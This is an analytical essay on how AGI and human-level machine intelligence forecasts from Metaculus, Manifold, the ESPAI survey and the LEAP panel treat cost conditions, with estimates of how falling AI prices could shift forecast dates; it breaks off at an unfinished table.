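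Judging a demonstration also takes discretion, because administrators must decide whether a Turing test was well designed and whether any participant cheated. Someone also has to stage the test, and the question stays open until they do. A commenter on Manifold suggested in 2025 that developers might already be able to adapt existing models to pass tests like those of the general AI question, if anyone tried. The ESPAI's instruction to "think feasibility", by contrast, would let a respondent count what machines could do even if nobody had tested it.

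### When passing the tests would not replace workers

The main objection to the Metaculus criteria is that a machine could meet them long before machines replace human labour. None of the required conversations or exams lasts more than two hours. An accountant or engineer may have to keep a project going for months, remember what a client wanted and correct mistakes discovered weeks later. A machine that can't do this could still meet the criteria, and so could one that does it well but costs more than the people it would replace.

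Metaculus users seem to expect many people to keep working. A companion question on Metaculus asks what share of the US population will be employed five years after AGI arrives. The combined forecast in 2026 was 39.7 per cent, roughly two-thirds of the present rate of about 60 per cent. The middle half of the forecast runs from 17.7 to 55.6 per cent, and only 28 people had taken part. The forecasters may expect machines to stay expensive, but they may equally expect employers to move slowly, governments to intervene or machines to struggle with long projects.

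Another companion question is about world economic growth in the same period. The forecast, from 35 people, is 7.4 per cent a year, which is more than double the usual rate in recent decades but far below the growth of an economy in which machines do everything. Growth questions take some account of cost without specifying a price, because machines that cost more than their work is worth would add little to output. They are a better guide than a list of exams to whether AI has become transformative, meaning that it changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

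The Metaculus date could also come too late. A company might sell AI that can do most office work while robots still can't assemble the model car. Or its models might fail the Turing test by disclosing that they are machines or by refusing a request that a human participant would answer.

So the general AI question differs from the HLMI definition in more than the missing cost condition. HLMI allows different machines to do different tasks, but the Metaculus question requires one system to pass all its tests. Passing as human is also arguably a task at which "being a human is intrinsically advantageous", which survey respondents are told to ignore under the HLMI definition. Machines could in principle reach HLMI first, so a later date on Metaculus would not contradict an earlier HLMI forecast.

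### A market about whether to hire the AI

Manifold's *In what specific year will we hit AGI?* puts price back into the definition, but not as a strict limit. Its creator, who uses the name dreev, starts from AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's idea of a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that an employer could take on much as it would a person who works from home. Physical work doesn't count.

The market's rules exclude an AI that is both slower than a person and more expensive than hiring one at market rates. Using the AI must also "commonly make sense". An AI can qualify if it is slower but much cheaper, or more expensive but much faster.

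Take a report that a person writes in a day for $320, and suppose that a machine writes a better one:

| Machine's price and time | HLMI cost condition | Manifold market |
|---|---|---|
| $100, ten minutes | Meets it | Could count |
| $100, three days | Meets it | Could count |
| $500, ten minutes | Fails | Could count |
| $500, three days | Fails | Does not count |

The definitions give different results for the third machine. A company that needs the report before a meeting this afternoon might gladly pay the extra $180, but the machine would still fail the ESPAI's test because it is not cheaper than the worker. The market's approach is closer to how employers choose, and to the phrase "cost effectively" in the economic reason that the ESPAI team gave for its definition.

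The question's creator later suggested a more exact rule, that almost everyone hiring a remote worker should prefer the AI, leaving aside legal, ethical and public-relations reasons for wanting a person. People might remain the better choice only at the extremes, such as a rare superstar who charges a fortune or a barely literate worker who charges very little. This rule avoids a problem with the HLMI definition, under which one very cheap worker can delay the date when HLMI counts as reached.

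The rule about employers' preferences also leaves a lot to decide, such as how many employers make something "common". The creator admitted to not knowing the threshold yet, and proposed comparing the AI with a median college-educated native speaker in a rich country. A week after suggesting the rule, the creator asked traders which level to use from a Google DeepMind paper that defines levels of AGI. The page carried a warning in capital letters not to trade until the definition was finished. Forty people traded anyway, and one later pulled out because the outcome would depend on judgement calls.

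Other markets on remote work handle cost less directly. A Manifold market on the automation of remote jobs by January 2027 requires AI systems that are commercially available and "deployed at scale", so that no remote job still needs a person except where the law requires one. Traders put the chance of this at 6 per cent. Few companies would deploy machines that cost more than their staff, but the rule is about adoption, which ESPAI respondents are told to disregard. In *Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?*, the creator promises to follow Aschenbrenner's verdict if he gives one, and otherwise to decide personally. A commenter pointed out that Aschenbrenner has a modest incentive to say his prediction came true.

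### Whether forecasters follow the fine print

Precise criteria help only if forecasters use them. Critics of the Metaculus questions suspect that many people see "AGI" in the title and give a date for whatever they take it to mean. They point to conditions that look hard to meet by the forecast dates. One condition allows no more than ten SAT exams in the training data, but AI companies rarely disclose what they train on, and large models have probably seen many more. Another is passing a Turing test, but judges could identify a public chatbot by its refusal to explain how to make a weapon. Other users reply that Metaculus forecasters are used to noticing where a question's wording differs from its intent.

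At least one forecaster openly ignores part of the criteria. In the comments on Manifold, a user called Haiku, who very probably wrote the cheap-hardware question, described skipping the Turing test condition in "any AGI question". Haiku cared more about whether AI could supplant people, economically or otherwise. A forecaster who makes that substitution may well think about wages, although the criteria don't mention them. Careless reading could therefore remove cost from an ESPAI answer but add it to a Metaculus one.

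The forecasts show some signs that forecasters paid attention to wording. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?*, asks about a test that two technologists, Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor, agreed for a bet. In late 2025, forecasters gave it an 85 per cent chance. The median date for a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, which the creator of the Manifold market considers stricter, was 10 May 2029. Interpolating between the published points of that forecast gives about a 55 per cent chance before 2030. Forecasters clearly distinguished the two tests, but they could have done so without reading the criteria, because the words "long, informed, adversarial" are in the second question's title.

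On a third Metaculus question, the median forecast is that the first superintelligent AI will appear 28.1 months after weak AGI. Adding that to the date for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the date for general AI. This order makes more sense if forecasters had the fine print in mind and expected the robot or the formal tests to cause a delay than if they went by the titles alone, because a superintelligence ought to be at least generally intelligent. However, adding medians from different groups of forecasters is unreliable, and 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI.

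A system might meet the criteria of Metaculus's general AI question without being AGI, and people have bet on this possibility. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, the creator will decide whether the system that resolves the Metaculus question deserves the name AGI. The market price implied a 76 per cent chance that it won't, though only seven people had traded.

None of this tests what most forecasters do. A platform could test it by randomly splitting its users into two groups and showing each group a question with the same title but different fine print, for example with and without a price limit. If the two groups' dates matched, the result would be as hard to interpret as in a split ballot on the ESPAI.

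### The ESPAI paper's comparison with Metaculus

Grace and colleagues (2025) compare their HLMI dates with other forecasts based on people's judgement and describe the results as similar.

| Forecast | Year made | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 2025 | 2031 |
| Metaculus | 2023 | 2039 |
| Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher | 2022 | 2040 |
| Samotsvety, a group of expert forecasters | 2023 | 2043 |
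| ESPAI, HLMI | 2023 | 2047 |
| ESPAI, HLMI | 2022 | 2060 |
| Holden Karnofsky, another AI safety expert | 2021 | 2060 |

The paper warns that definitions differ. Some forecasts concern AGI and others transformative AI, and an AI "might have a transformative impact on the economy without being general". But this warning appears in a discussion of why people's judgements differ from the results of mathematical models, some of which give dates after 2100. The comparison with Metaculus doesn't mention cost or explain that Metaculus asks about a short list of tests, while HLMI covers every task.

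In 2023 the Metaculus date was eight years earlier than the ESPAI's. ESPAI respondents may have allowed extra time for machines to become cheap, but the format of the ESPAI question can account for the whole difference by itself. In the fixed-probabilities framing the date was 2040, only a year after the Metaculus median. Metaculus uses neither of the ESPAI's formats. Its forecasters draw a probability curve over possible dates and see both the years and the percentages as they do so.

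The gap between the 2023 survey and the Metaculus median is eight years using the 2023 Metaculus median and 16 years using the 2025 one, because the Metaculus median moved eight years earlier in between. The 16-year gap makes a large cost effect look more plausible, but half of it comes from comparing forecasts made at different times. Newer ESPAI forecasts, had they been published, might have shown an equally large shift among AI researchers.

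*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also compares the 2047 survey date with forecasts from prediction markets and other methods. It attributes part of the disagreement to different targets: technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society. Machines that can do the work for less than people are paid fall between the first two, because they are cheap enough as well as capable but may not have been deployed. The review's summary paraphrases HLMI as machines outperforming humans at every task, which leaves out the survey's cost condition.

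Who answers can matter far more than any of these distinctions. In a 2022 tournament, 33 superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, considered essentially the same criteria as the general AI question on Metaculus. Their median forecast was a 25 per cent chance that AI would meet them by 2048. In December 2024, Metaculus users gave the same chance by 2027. The release of ChatGPT in between probably explains some of the 21-year difference, but cost explains none of it, because neither question had a cost condition.

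## Recent expert panels: a stated price limit or no cost condition

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025, replaces the vague "more cheaply" with a comparison between computing costs and a professional's salary. Another recent survey, by AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, very probably used the ESPAI's cost wording in its question, although a published summary of the survey mentions only ability.

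### A limit set by 2025 salaries

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy. They receive about $167 per survey, spend a median of 44 minutes on each, roughly three times as long as the ESPAI takes, and give written reasons for their forecasts.

The first survey covered three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. Panelists were told to consider capabilities and not adoption, much as in the ESPAI. They were to count a capability only if an AI system could achieve it "inexpensively" and "reliably". "Inexpensively" means at "a computational cost not exceeding the salary of an appropriate 2025 human professional" who is "using the same amount of time to attempt the task". "Reliably" depends on context, but typically means at least as reliably as people who did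 the task professionally in 2025.

Suppose an analyst earned $50 an hour in 2025 and took eight hours to write a market report, for $400 in total. An AI that also takes eight hours and uses $300 of computing is within the price limit. So is one that uses exactly $400, although HLMI would require it to cost less. An AI that makes serious mistakes more often than the analyst does not qualify, whatever it costs.

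The rule is harder to apply when the AI and the analyst take different amounts of time. "The same amount of time" could mean the time the AI needs or the time the analyst needs:

| AI's time and computing cost | Limit based on the AI's time | Limit based on the analyst's time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours, $300 | $400: passes | $400: passes |
| 10 minutes, $20 | $8.33: fails | $400: passes |
| 80 hours, $800 | $4,000: passes | $400: fails |

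Using the AI's time gives strange results. A $20 report fails because the AI wrote it too quickly, while one that costs twice the analyst's pay passes. The institute probably meant to compare the cost of the whole job, but the rule's grammar allows either reading.

The LEAP rule settles several points that the ESPAI leaves to respondents. The machine must cost no more than an appropriate professional's salary, so one person willing to work for almost nothing cannot keep the condition from being met. The salary is fixed at its 2025 level, so later automation cannot change the standard by pushing wages up or down. The machine's cost includes only computing, not the developer's staff. The rule doesn't specify a country, or whether the professional is average or outstanding. It also doesn't mention inflation, or the insurance and office space that employers pay for on top of a salary.

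The largest gap in the LEAP limit is that it leaves out the cost of a robot's body, although robots appear in all three scenarios. A household robot that costs $200,000, lasts 10,000 hours and uses $1 of computing an hour would cost $21 an hour in total. If a housekeeper earns $18 an hour, the robot is too expensive for the HLMI definition, but it easily passes the LEAP limit, which counts only the $1 of computing. LEAP is therefore much more lenient than the ESPAI about the price of physical work, though it is more exact about the price of desk work.

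### What the panel forecast

In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all of those that would take up to five days, and in the rapid scenario, no human freelancer can outperform it. Robots can load dishwashers in some homes in the slow scenario and fix the plumbing in any home in the world in the rapid one.

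The survey asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists will say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matches AI progress to date. On average, experts expected 23 per cent to choose the rapid scenario and 28 per cent the slow one, which leaves 49 per cent for the moderate one. Even the rapid scenario does not require machines to do every task, so these figures cannot give a date for HLMI.

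A later LEAP survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), did ask for a date, with a different price limit. The report covers answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system's inference cost (the cost of running it) must be no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour.

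By that standard, an AI could spend $2,000 producing the report that the analyst produces for $400. The higher limit makes some sense for a machine that has to beat nine out of ten professionals, since employers often pay extra for outstanding people. But few employers would pay five times as much for most routine work, so this AGI could exist for years before it was worth using widely.

The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most LEAP panelists will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047.

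The 2050 date is easy to misread because it leaves out the 20 per cent chance that panelists will not agree in time. Combining the medians gives an overall chance by 2050 of only

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

The overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional chance is 62.5 per cent (0.5 / 0.8). That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the overall 50 per cent year is about 2057. The calculation is rough because the median probability and the median dates may come from different people.

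On most points this AGI should be easier to achieve than HLMI. It doesn't have to do physical work, and it is allowed to fail at a tenth of the tasks and to cost more than people do. Yet the LEAP date is later than the ESPAI's 2047, which came from a survey two and a half years earlier. The definition is stricter in requiring a commercial product that beats very good professionals. The question also depends on when a majority of panelists agree, which may be some time after the system appears. The panel includes economists and policy specialists as well as AI researchers. Any of these differences could outweigh a generous price limit, so the comparison can't show how much the limit matters.

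A footnote in the institute's post describes AGI as a commercial system that "outperforms the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This description raises the human standard from the 90th percentile to the top. It also omits the cost condition, as the ESPAI team's abstracts did, even though the condition now included a specific price limit.

### Whether panelists think about price

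LEAP could provide much better evidence on this than the ESPAI, because its panelists have written 1.7 million words explaining their forecasts. The published themes show that at least some of them think about cost. In the second survey, the institute asked an open question about the main barriers to adopting AI. It grouped the answers into eight barriers for a forecasting question in the third survey, including "cost issues". The others were unreliability, restrictive regulations, poor data, integration problems, too few uses, limited AI literacy and social or cultural resistance.

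But that question was about adoption, which panelists were supposed to set aside when they judged the scenarios. A panelist who worries about the cost of installing AI in a hospital may never have compared computing costs with a doctor's salary. To show that panelists used the price limit, the institute would need to find such comparisons in their reasons for the scenario forecasts.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public about scenarios nearly identical to LEAP's. Its questionnaire repeats LEAP's definition of "inexpensively" word for word, including the price limit. The main text shortens this to doing things "as inexpensively and as reliably as humans today", which supports reading the definition as a comparison of the cost of the whole job.

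Respondents forecast the US economy both overall and assuming the rapid scenario comes true. In that scenario, machines surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks, with computing costs no higher than a professional's salary. Even in that scenario, economists expected the economy to grow by only 3.5 per cent a year around 2050, with 55 per cent of adults still in the labour force, compared with 62 per cent now. Across all the experts, Karger and colleagues attribute about half of that fall, or roughly 10 million lost jobs, to AI.

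These forecasts seem low if respondents pictured machines that were better than most workers and no more expensive. They make more sense if respondents expected regulation and slow-moving firms to delay adoption for decades, or counted costs that the limit excludes, such as those of robot bodies. Some may have forgotten the limit, which is a single sentence followed by more than 700 words of scenarios.

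The reasons experts gave for expecting growth to stay close to past trends don't settle the matter. The experts mentioned slow adoption, an ageing population, policy responses, possible infrastructure bottlenecks and the history of earlier technologies. The paper doesn't list the price of AI relative to wages among the themes, but a careful respondent had little reason to discuss it in the rapid scenario, where the price limit already means that computing is affordable.

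The experts disagreed mainly because they had different views about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they had different views about how fast AI would progress. They evidently didn't expect the same consequences even though they were working with the same price limit.

### Different readings of the same scenario

A precise limit cannot help much if people disagree about what the rest of the question describes. Yarrow (2025) argued in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that even the slow scenario was "either nearly AGI or AGI outright". Yarrow thought the lack of an option with less progress might push panelists towards expecting more.

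Connacher Murphy, an author of the LEAP report, replied in the comments, adding that such posts are not official positions of the institute. Contrary to Yarrow, some panelists had thought that the slow scenario had already been achieved. Murphy also noted that panelists choose the scenario that *best matches* progress, so they can choose the slow one even if AI advances less than it describes. More scenarios would have made the survey longer and perhaps the answers worse. Murphy described LEAP as a "portfolio of questions", most of which depend much less on personal judgement.

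That is a good defence of LEAP as a whole, but it concedes much of the objection to this question. If one panelist thinks the slow scenario describes AI in 2025 and another thinks it describes something close to AGI, the same forecast from both can't mean the same thing. Yarrow suggested several reasons for such differences, including that people may disagree about whether an AI that succeeds half the time "can" do a task, or whether a terrible novel counts as a novel, despite instructions meant to settle these points. Yarrow did not include price among the reasons, despite having quoted the "inexpensively" rule in full.

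The institute has had trouble with wording elsewhere. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI use in schools from their analysis because forecasters had interpreted it in opposing ways, even after extensive checking. The panelists were generally careful, and the team excluded only two experts for writing very little and finishing very quickly.

Yarrow and another forum user, titotal, also persuaded the institute to correct how it reported the scenario results. It had written that experts saw a 23 per cent chance of the rapid scenario. But somebody who is certain that 23 per cent of panelists will choose the rapid scenario and 77 per cent the moderate one sees almost no chance that the rapid scenario will be the most popular choice. In December 2025, Yarrow noted that the institute had changed the wording to refer to the expected share of panelists. The study of economic effects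 avoids the problem because its respondents estimate how likely each scenario is to be the most common choice.

Murphy wrote that LEAP was also testing how question framing affects answers. A split-ballot test of the "inexpensively" rule could show whether reading it changes panelists' forecasts and, because panelists explain their forecasts, whether it leads them to mention price more often.

### The HLMI forecast of 2030

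Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, ran a survey that mainly asked for forecasts of AI progress that year but also asked when respondents expected HLMI. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a median date of 2030 and defines HLMI as "AIs being better than humans at every cognitive task". Going by that summary, the survey had no cost condition.

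Two other accounts of the question include a cost condition. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, quotes the definition as machines that "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Year of machine intelligence outperforming humans*, a Metaculus question contributed by the survey's community, uses the phrase "every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers".

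It is therefore very likely that respondents saw the cost words and that the AI Futures Project left them out of its summary. It is less certain that they also saw the word "cognitive", which appears in two of the three accounts. Epoch AI describes the definition as "seemingly including robotics", which it seems to have inferred from a version without that word.

| Forecast | Work covered | Price limit | Date |
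|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2023 | Every task | Cheaper than human workers | 50% chance by 2047 |
| LEAP on AGI, 2026 | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in non-physical occupations | Running cost up to five times human labour | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Digest survey, around the start of 2025 | Every task, or every cognitive task | Very probably cheaper than human workers | Half of respondents expected it by 2030 |
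| Metaculus version, mid-2026 | Every cognitive task | Cheaper than human workers | April 2028 |

If the AI Digest question covered only cognitive tasks, its HLMI would be much easier to reach than the ESPAI's. An AI that did all office work for a few cents an hour would qualify even if no robot could repair a roof. Leaving out physical work would also make the cost condition easier to satisfy, because the AI would not need a robot body. The cost conditions in the two definitions could then cover very different expenses even if they were worded identically.

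The respondents were also different. AI Digest recruited most of its 421 forecasters through X and its newsletter. Of all respondents, 73 per cent claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, but 80 per cent of those had five years or less, so only about 15 per cent of all respondents had more than five years' experience. Three-quarters saw more than a 10 per cent chance that HLMI would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction, and Epoch AI considers their views fairly common within the AI safety community. The respondents are not a sample of AI researchers, though people who follow a newsletter about AI progress may have good reasons to expect it to be fast.

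The two dates were also calculated differently. AI Digest's 2030 is the median of the dates its respondents gave for HLMI, while the ESPAI's 2047 comes from averaged probability curves. In 2023, the ESPAI asked respondents directly how many years it would take for HLMI to become 50 per cent likely. Their median answer was 20 years, or 2043, which is more comparable with AI Digest's figure and narrows the gap from 17 years to 13. Some of the remaining gap may reflect AI's progress in the roughly 15 months between the surveys.

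The AI Futures Project suggests that the world is "naively" on track for HLMI in 2030, because the same forecasters were about right on AI benchmarks in 2025. But respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast 2025's developments about as well as those who expected it sooner, so the results don't favour either group's date. The benchmarks also measured whether AI could solve problems in areas such as mathematics and programming, but didn't compare its cost with human pay.

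The survey's only forecast about money was much less accurate. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Customers found AI worth paying for sooner than these forecasters expected, but many bought it to help their workers, and AI can do that without being cheaper than the workers.

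## How far the cost condition could move a forecast date

If machines become cheap soon after they become capable, a researcher who overlooks the words "and more cheaply" would give nearly the same date as one who applies them. This third view depends on how prices behave rather than on how respondents read the question.

On its page about human-level AI, AI Impacts gives the view some support. Few applications cost more than ten times as much to run as a human, which suggests that an AI project's price would soon fall to the human level. But AI Impacts also warns that the delay is hard to infer, because some applications do cost more and an early system might be much slower than a person. The applications in use are also mostly affordable ones, because companies seldom build a machine that costs 100 times as much as the worker it would replace. The HLMI question is about feasibility, so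 it also covers machines that nobody has a commercial reason to run.

### How long prices take to catch up

Let *R* be the machine's cost for a piece of work divided by a person's cost for the same work, at the moment when the machine first becomes capable of it. Let *f* be the factor by which the machine's cost falls each year. After *t* years the ratio is *R* / *f*ᵗ, and it reaches 1 when

*t* = ln *R* / ln *f*

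A machine that starts at 100 times the human cost reaches cost parity in 2 years if its price falls tenfold each year, and in 4.2 years if it falls threefold. If the price falls by only 30 per cent a year (*f* = 1/0.7), as it might for physical equipment, parity takes 12.9 years. If the machine is already cheaper than a human (*R* below 1), the cost condition adds no delay.

*R* has to be measured per task, so AI Impacts' point about speed applies here. A machine that costs 10 times as much per hour as a person and takes 20 times as long has an *R* of 200.

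The delay also depends on which wage is used. Comparing the machine with someone paid a tenth as much multiplies *R* by ten, which adds one year to the delay if prices fall tenfold a year and 6.5 years if they fall by 30 per cent a year. The LEAP survey's limit of five times the human cost would bring the date forward by one year if prices fall fivefold a year, and by 4.5 years if they fall by 30 per cent a year.

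HLMI requires machines to do every task more cheaply than people, so a slow fall in the price of a single task can delay it. Suppose 1,000 tasks all become possible in 2040 at 100 times the human cost. For 999 of them, the price falls tenfold a year, so machines do them more cheaply than people from 2042. For the last one, the price falls by 30 per cent a year, which delays HLMI by almost 13 years, to about 2053, even though the average delay per task is only two years.

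### What AI costs on professional tasks

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed comparisons of AI costs with professional pay. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work. Other experts then compared the AI's result with a professional's, without being told which was which. On the 220 tasks in the cost analysis, a professional took an average of 404 minutes, worth $361 at the median wage for the occupation. GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper, at about 76 cents a task.

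Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that leading models did office tasks roughly a hundred times faster and cheaper than experts, but noted that these figures leave out the human effort needed in a real workplace.

Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated what happens when an expert checks each result and redoes the work if it isn't good enough. With one attempt by the model, the expected cost is

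*M* + *V* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

where *M* is the charge for the model, *V* is the cost of the expert's review, *H* is the cost of doing the task by hand, and *w* is the share of tasks on which graders preferred the model's result. Reviewing took 109 minutes on average and cost $86. For GPT-5, with a *w* of 39 per cent, the total is 0.76 + 86 + 0.61 × 361, or about $307. The saving shrinks from a factor of 474 to a factor of 1.18.

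| Model | Preferred to the human's work | Times cheaper, model charge only | With review, one attempt | With review, repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-4o was the cheapest model to run, but using it cost more than not using it. At these review costs, trying a model once saves money only if graders prefer its work on more than about 24 per cent of tasks (86.76 / 361).

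Most of the extra cost in GDPval, shown in the last two columns, reflects a lack of ability and should disappear as the ability arrives, so it is weak evidence that cost could delay HLMI for office work. Nearly all the expense comes from people checking the model's work and redoing it, whereas HLMI requires machines that are unaided and better than human workers. A machine that met the quality requirement would leave nothing to redo. Even if an expert still spent $86 reviewing each result, the work would cost less than a quarter of the professional's $361. The calculation also leaves out what employers spend on reviewing human work.

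A more capable model may cost more to run than GPT-5, but the charge could rise about 360-fold before the total, including the review, matched the professional's pay.

Experts rated roughly 3 per cent of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, for example a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud, and the calculation leaves out the cost of the damage they do. GPT-5 lost to the human on at most 61 per cent of tasks, so catastrophic failures affect at most about 1.8 per cent of all tasks. If each one did $20,000 of damage, the expected loss could be as much as about $366 a task, enough to cancel the whole saving from using the model unchecked. People make catastrophic mistakes too, but Patwardhan and colleagues did not measure how often.

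The GDPval tasks are also easier to hand over than much office work. They come with full instructions and don't require talking to colleagues or using a company's own software. GPT-5 did worse when the instructions left out context, and models in general did worse on longer tasks.

### What AI costs at the limit of its ability

The average cost of tasks that models can already do may be a poor guide to HLMI, which depends on the last and probably hardest task. The research organisation METR has data on how costs rise as models approach their limits. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) describes the method. People and AI agents attempted 170 tasks, and METR recorded how long the successful people took and how often the agents succeeded. An agent's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds on half of its attempts.

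In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord used a METR chart to estimate what agents cost per hour of human work replaced. He divided the cost of reaching a given time horizon by the length of that horizon. The human software engineers on the chart cost at least $120 an hour.

| Model | Shorter tasks | Longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 an hour | $13 an hour |
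| GPT-5 | $13 an hour | $120 an hour |
| o3 | $40 an hour | $350 an hour |

The same model can cost 9 to 33 times as much per hour on long tasks as on short ones. Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs were also rising exponentially from one model to the next, which would mean that practical uses of agents increasingly lag behind what they can do in principle.

Even the highest of these figures implies a short delay. At $350 an hour, o3 costs 2.9 times as much as the engineer. Ord's hourly figures leave out the cost of failed attempts. If half the attempts fail and each failure costs as much as a success, the ratio doubles to 5.8. If the price fell fivefold each year, the two costs would be equal after 1.1 years.

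The figures for GPT-5 and o3 may also be too high. Ord points out that METR seems to have estimated them from the prices of an older model, o1, and that the true costs could be several times lower. The method probably also overstates the cost of a typical task, because an agent's time horizon depends partly on its successes with tasks longer than the horizon, which need a larger budget.

METR's tasks suit machines better than most jobs do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they are mainly software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems with clear instructions and results that a program can score, so nobody has to pay a person to check the work. The human completion times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of an experienced employee who knows the project, who would finish sooner and so cost less.

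### When more money stops helping

Another METR study compares people and agents on an open-ended problem, where both can always spend more. METR (2026) calls the result an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people achieve more per dollar than the agent. Its example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. METR put the human cost of a 1 per cent speedup at about $2,500, or 16 hours at $150 an hour, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind each record.

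METR then gave each of six AI runs up to $10,000 over five days. The two oldest models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, made no real progress, so their expenditure horizon was zero. The others had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the highest, with a speedup of about 1.5 per cent, which would have cost around $3,750 if people had done the work.

Failed attempts count on both sides, since contributors spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work and the agents' costs include every experiment. Experiments made up roughly 70 to 90 per cent of those costs, while METR left out the contributors' much smaller spending on computing. METR re-ran the agents' solutions to remove gains due to chance, and the contest's maintainer judged which changes were good enough to adopt. By the maintainer's standard, only about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's gain would count, but the published horizon still includes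 the rest.

The horizon also depends heavily on the estimate of human cost. Opus 4.8's horizon falls from $3,300 to $120 if people need only $1,000 for each 1 per cent, and rises to $14,400 if they need $10,000.

METR's cost curves suggest that these results reflect limited capability rather than high cost. The agents ran out of good ideas, and METR expects that a cheaper set-up would not much change the largest speedup or the horizon. The delay formula doesn't apply here, because no fall in price would turn a 1.5 per cent speedup into a 10 per cent one. A survey respondent should treat this as a reason for a later capability date, not a later cost date. Newer models may already do better. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, which came out after the models in its study.

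The clearest case of a machine that was capable before it was affordable comes from ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy. The education company DeepLearning.AI reports in *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* that a score of 88 per cent cost roughly $4,500 per puzzle in late 2024. If a person paid $30 an hour needs ten minutes for a puzzle, the human cost is $5, and the machine cost 900 times as much. The machine would match the human cost in about three years if its cost fell tenfold each year, or in 4.2 years if it fell fivefold.

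The next version of the test shows the opposite problem, a machine that was cheap but not good enough. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best contest entry solved 24 per cent of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.20 per puzzle, although at least two untrained people had solved each puzzle.

Public rankings of such tests tend to omit the most expensive successes. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, so it would leave out a machine that solved everything for $1 million, even though that machine would be highly relevant to the question of human-level AI at any cost.

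### How fast prices fall

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how quickly a fixed level of performance becomes cheaper. They took models on the market between April 2024 and October 2025 and multiplied the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) used on each benchmark by the lowest available price. The price of a given score on science and mathematics questions fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They attribute about a factor of 3 to better algorithms, after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition.

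The rate of decline varied widely around the average. On the science questions, the price of achieving the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. The software engineering benchmark, which is the closest to paid work, had just 21 data points, and these are consistent with no fall in price.

Epoch AI had earlier found that the price per token fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and score. The price per answer can fall more slowly, because recent models often write far more tokens to reach an answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) lowers the estimate to roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, for example, the cost of getting about 27 per cent right fell to a third in eight months, which is equivalent to a 5.2-fold fall a year.

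Listed token prices have fallen more slowly. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found that they halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones. At those rates, a machine that costs 100 times as much as a person would take 7.3 or 10.3 years to match the person's cost. But economy models usually improve each year as well as getting cheaper, so the price of a fixed level of ability falls faster than these rates suggest.

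The performance per dollar of computer chips alone has risen more slowly still, by 49 per cent a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026).

The table combines these rates with three starting costs. The highest is 200,000 times the human cost, which comes from comparing AI Impacts' imaginary machine, at $10 billion a year, with a salary of $50,000.

| Yearly fall in cost | Starts at 3 times human cost | 100 times | 200,000 times |
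|---|---|---|---|
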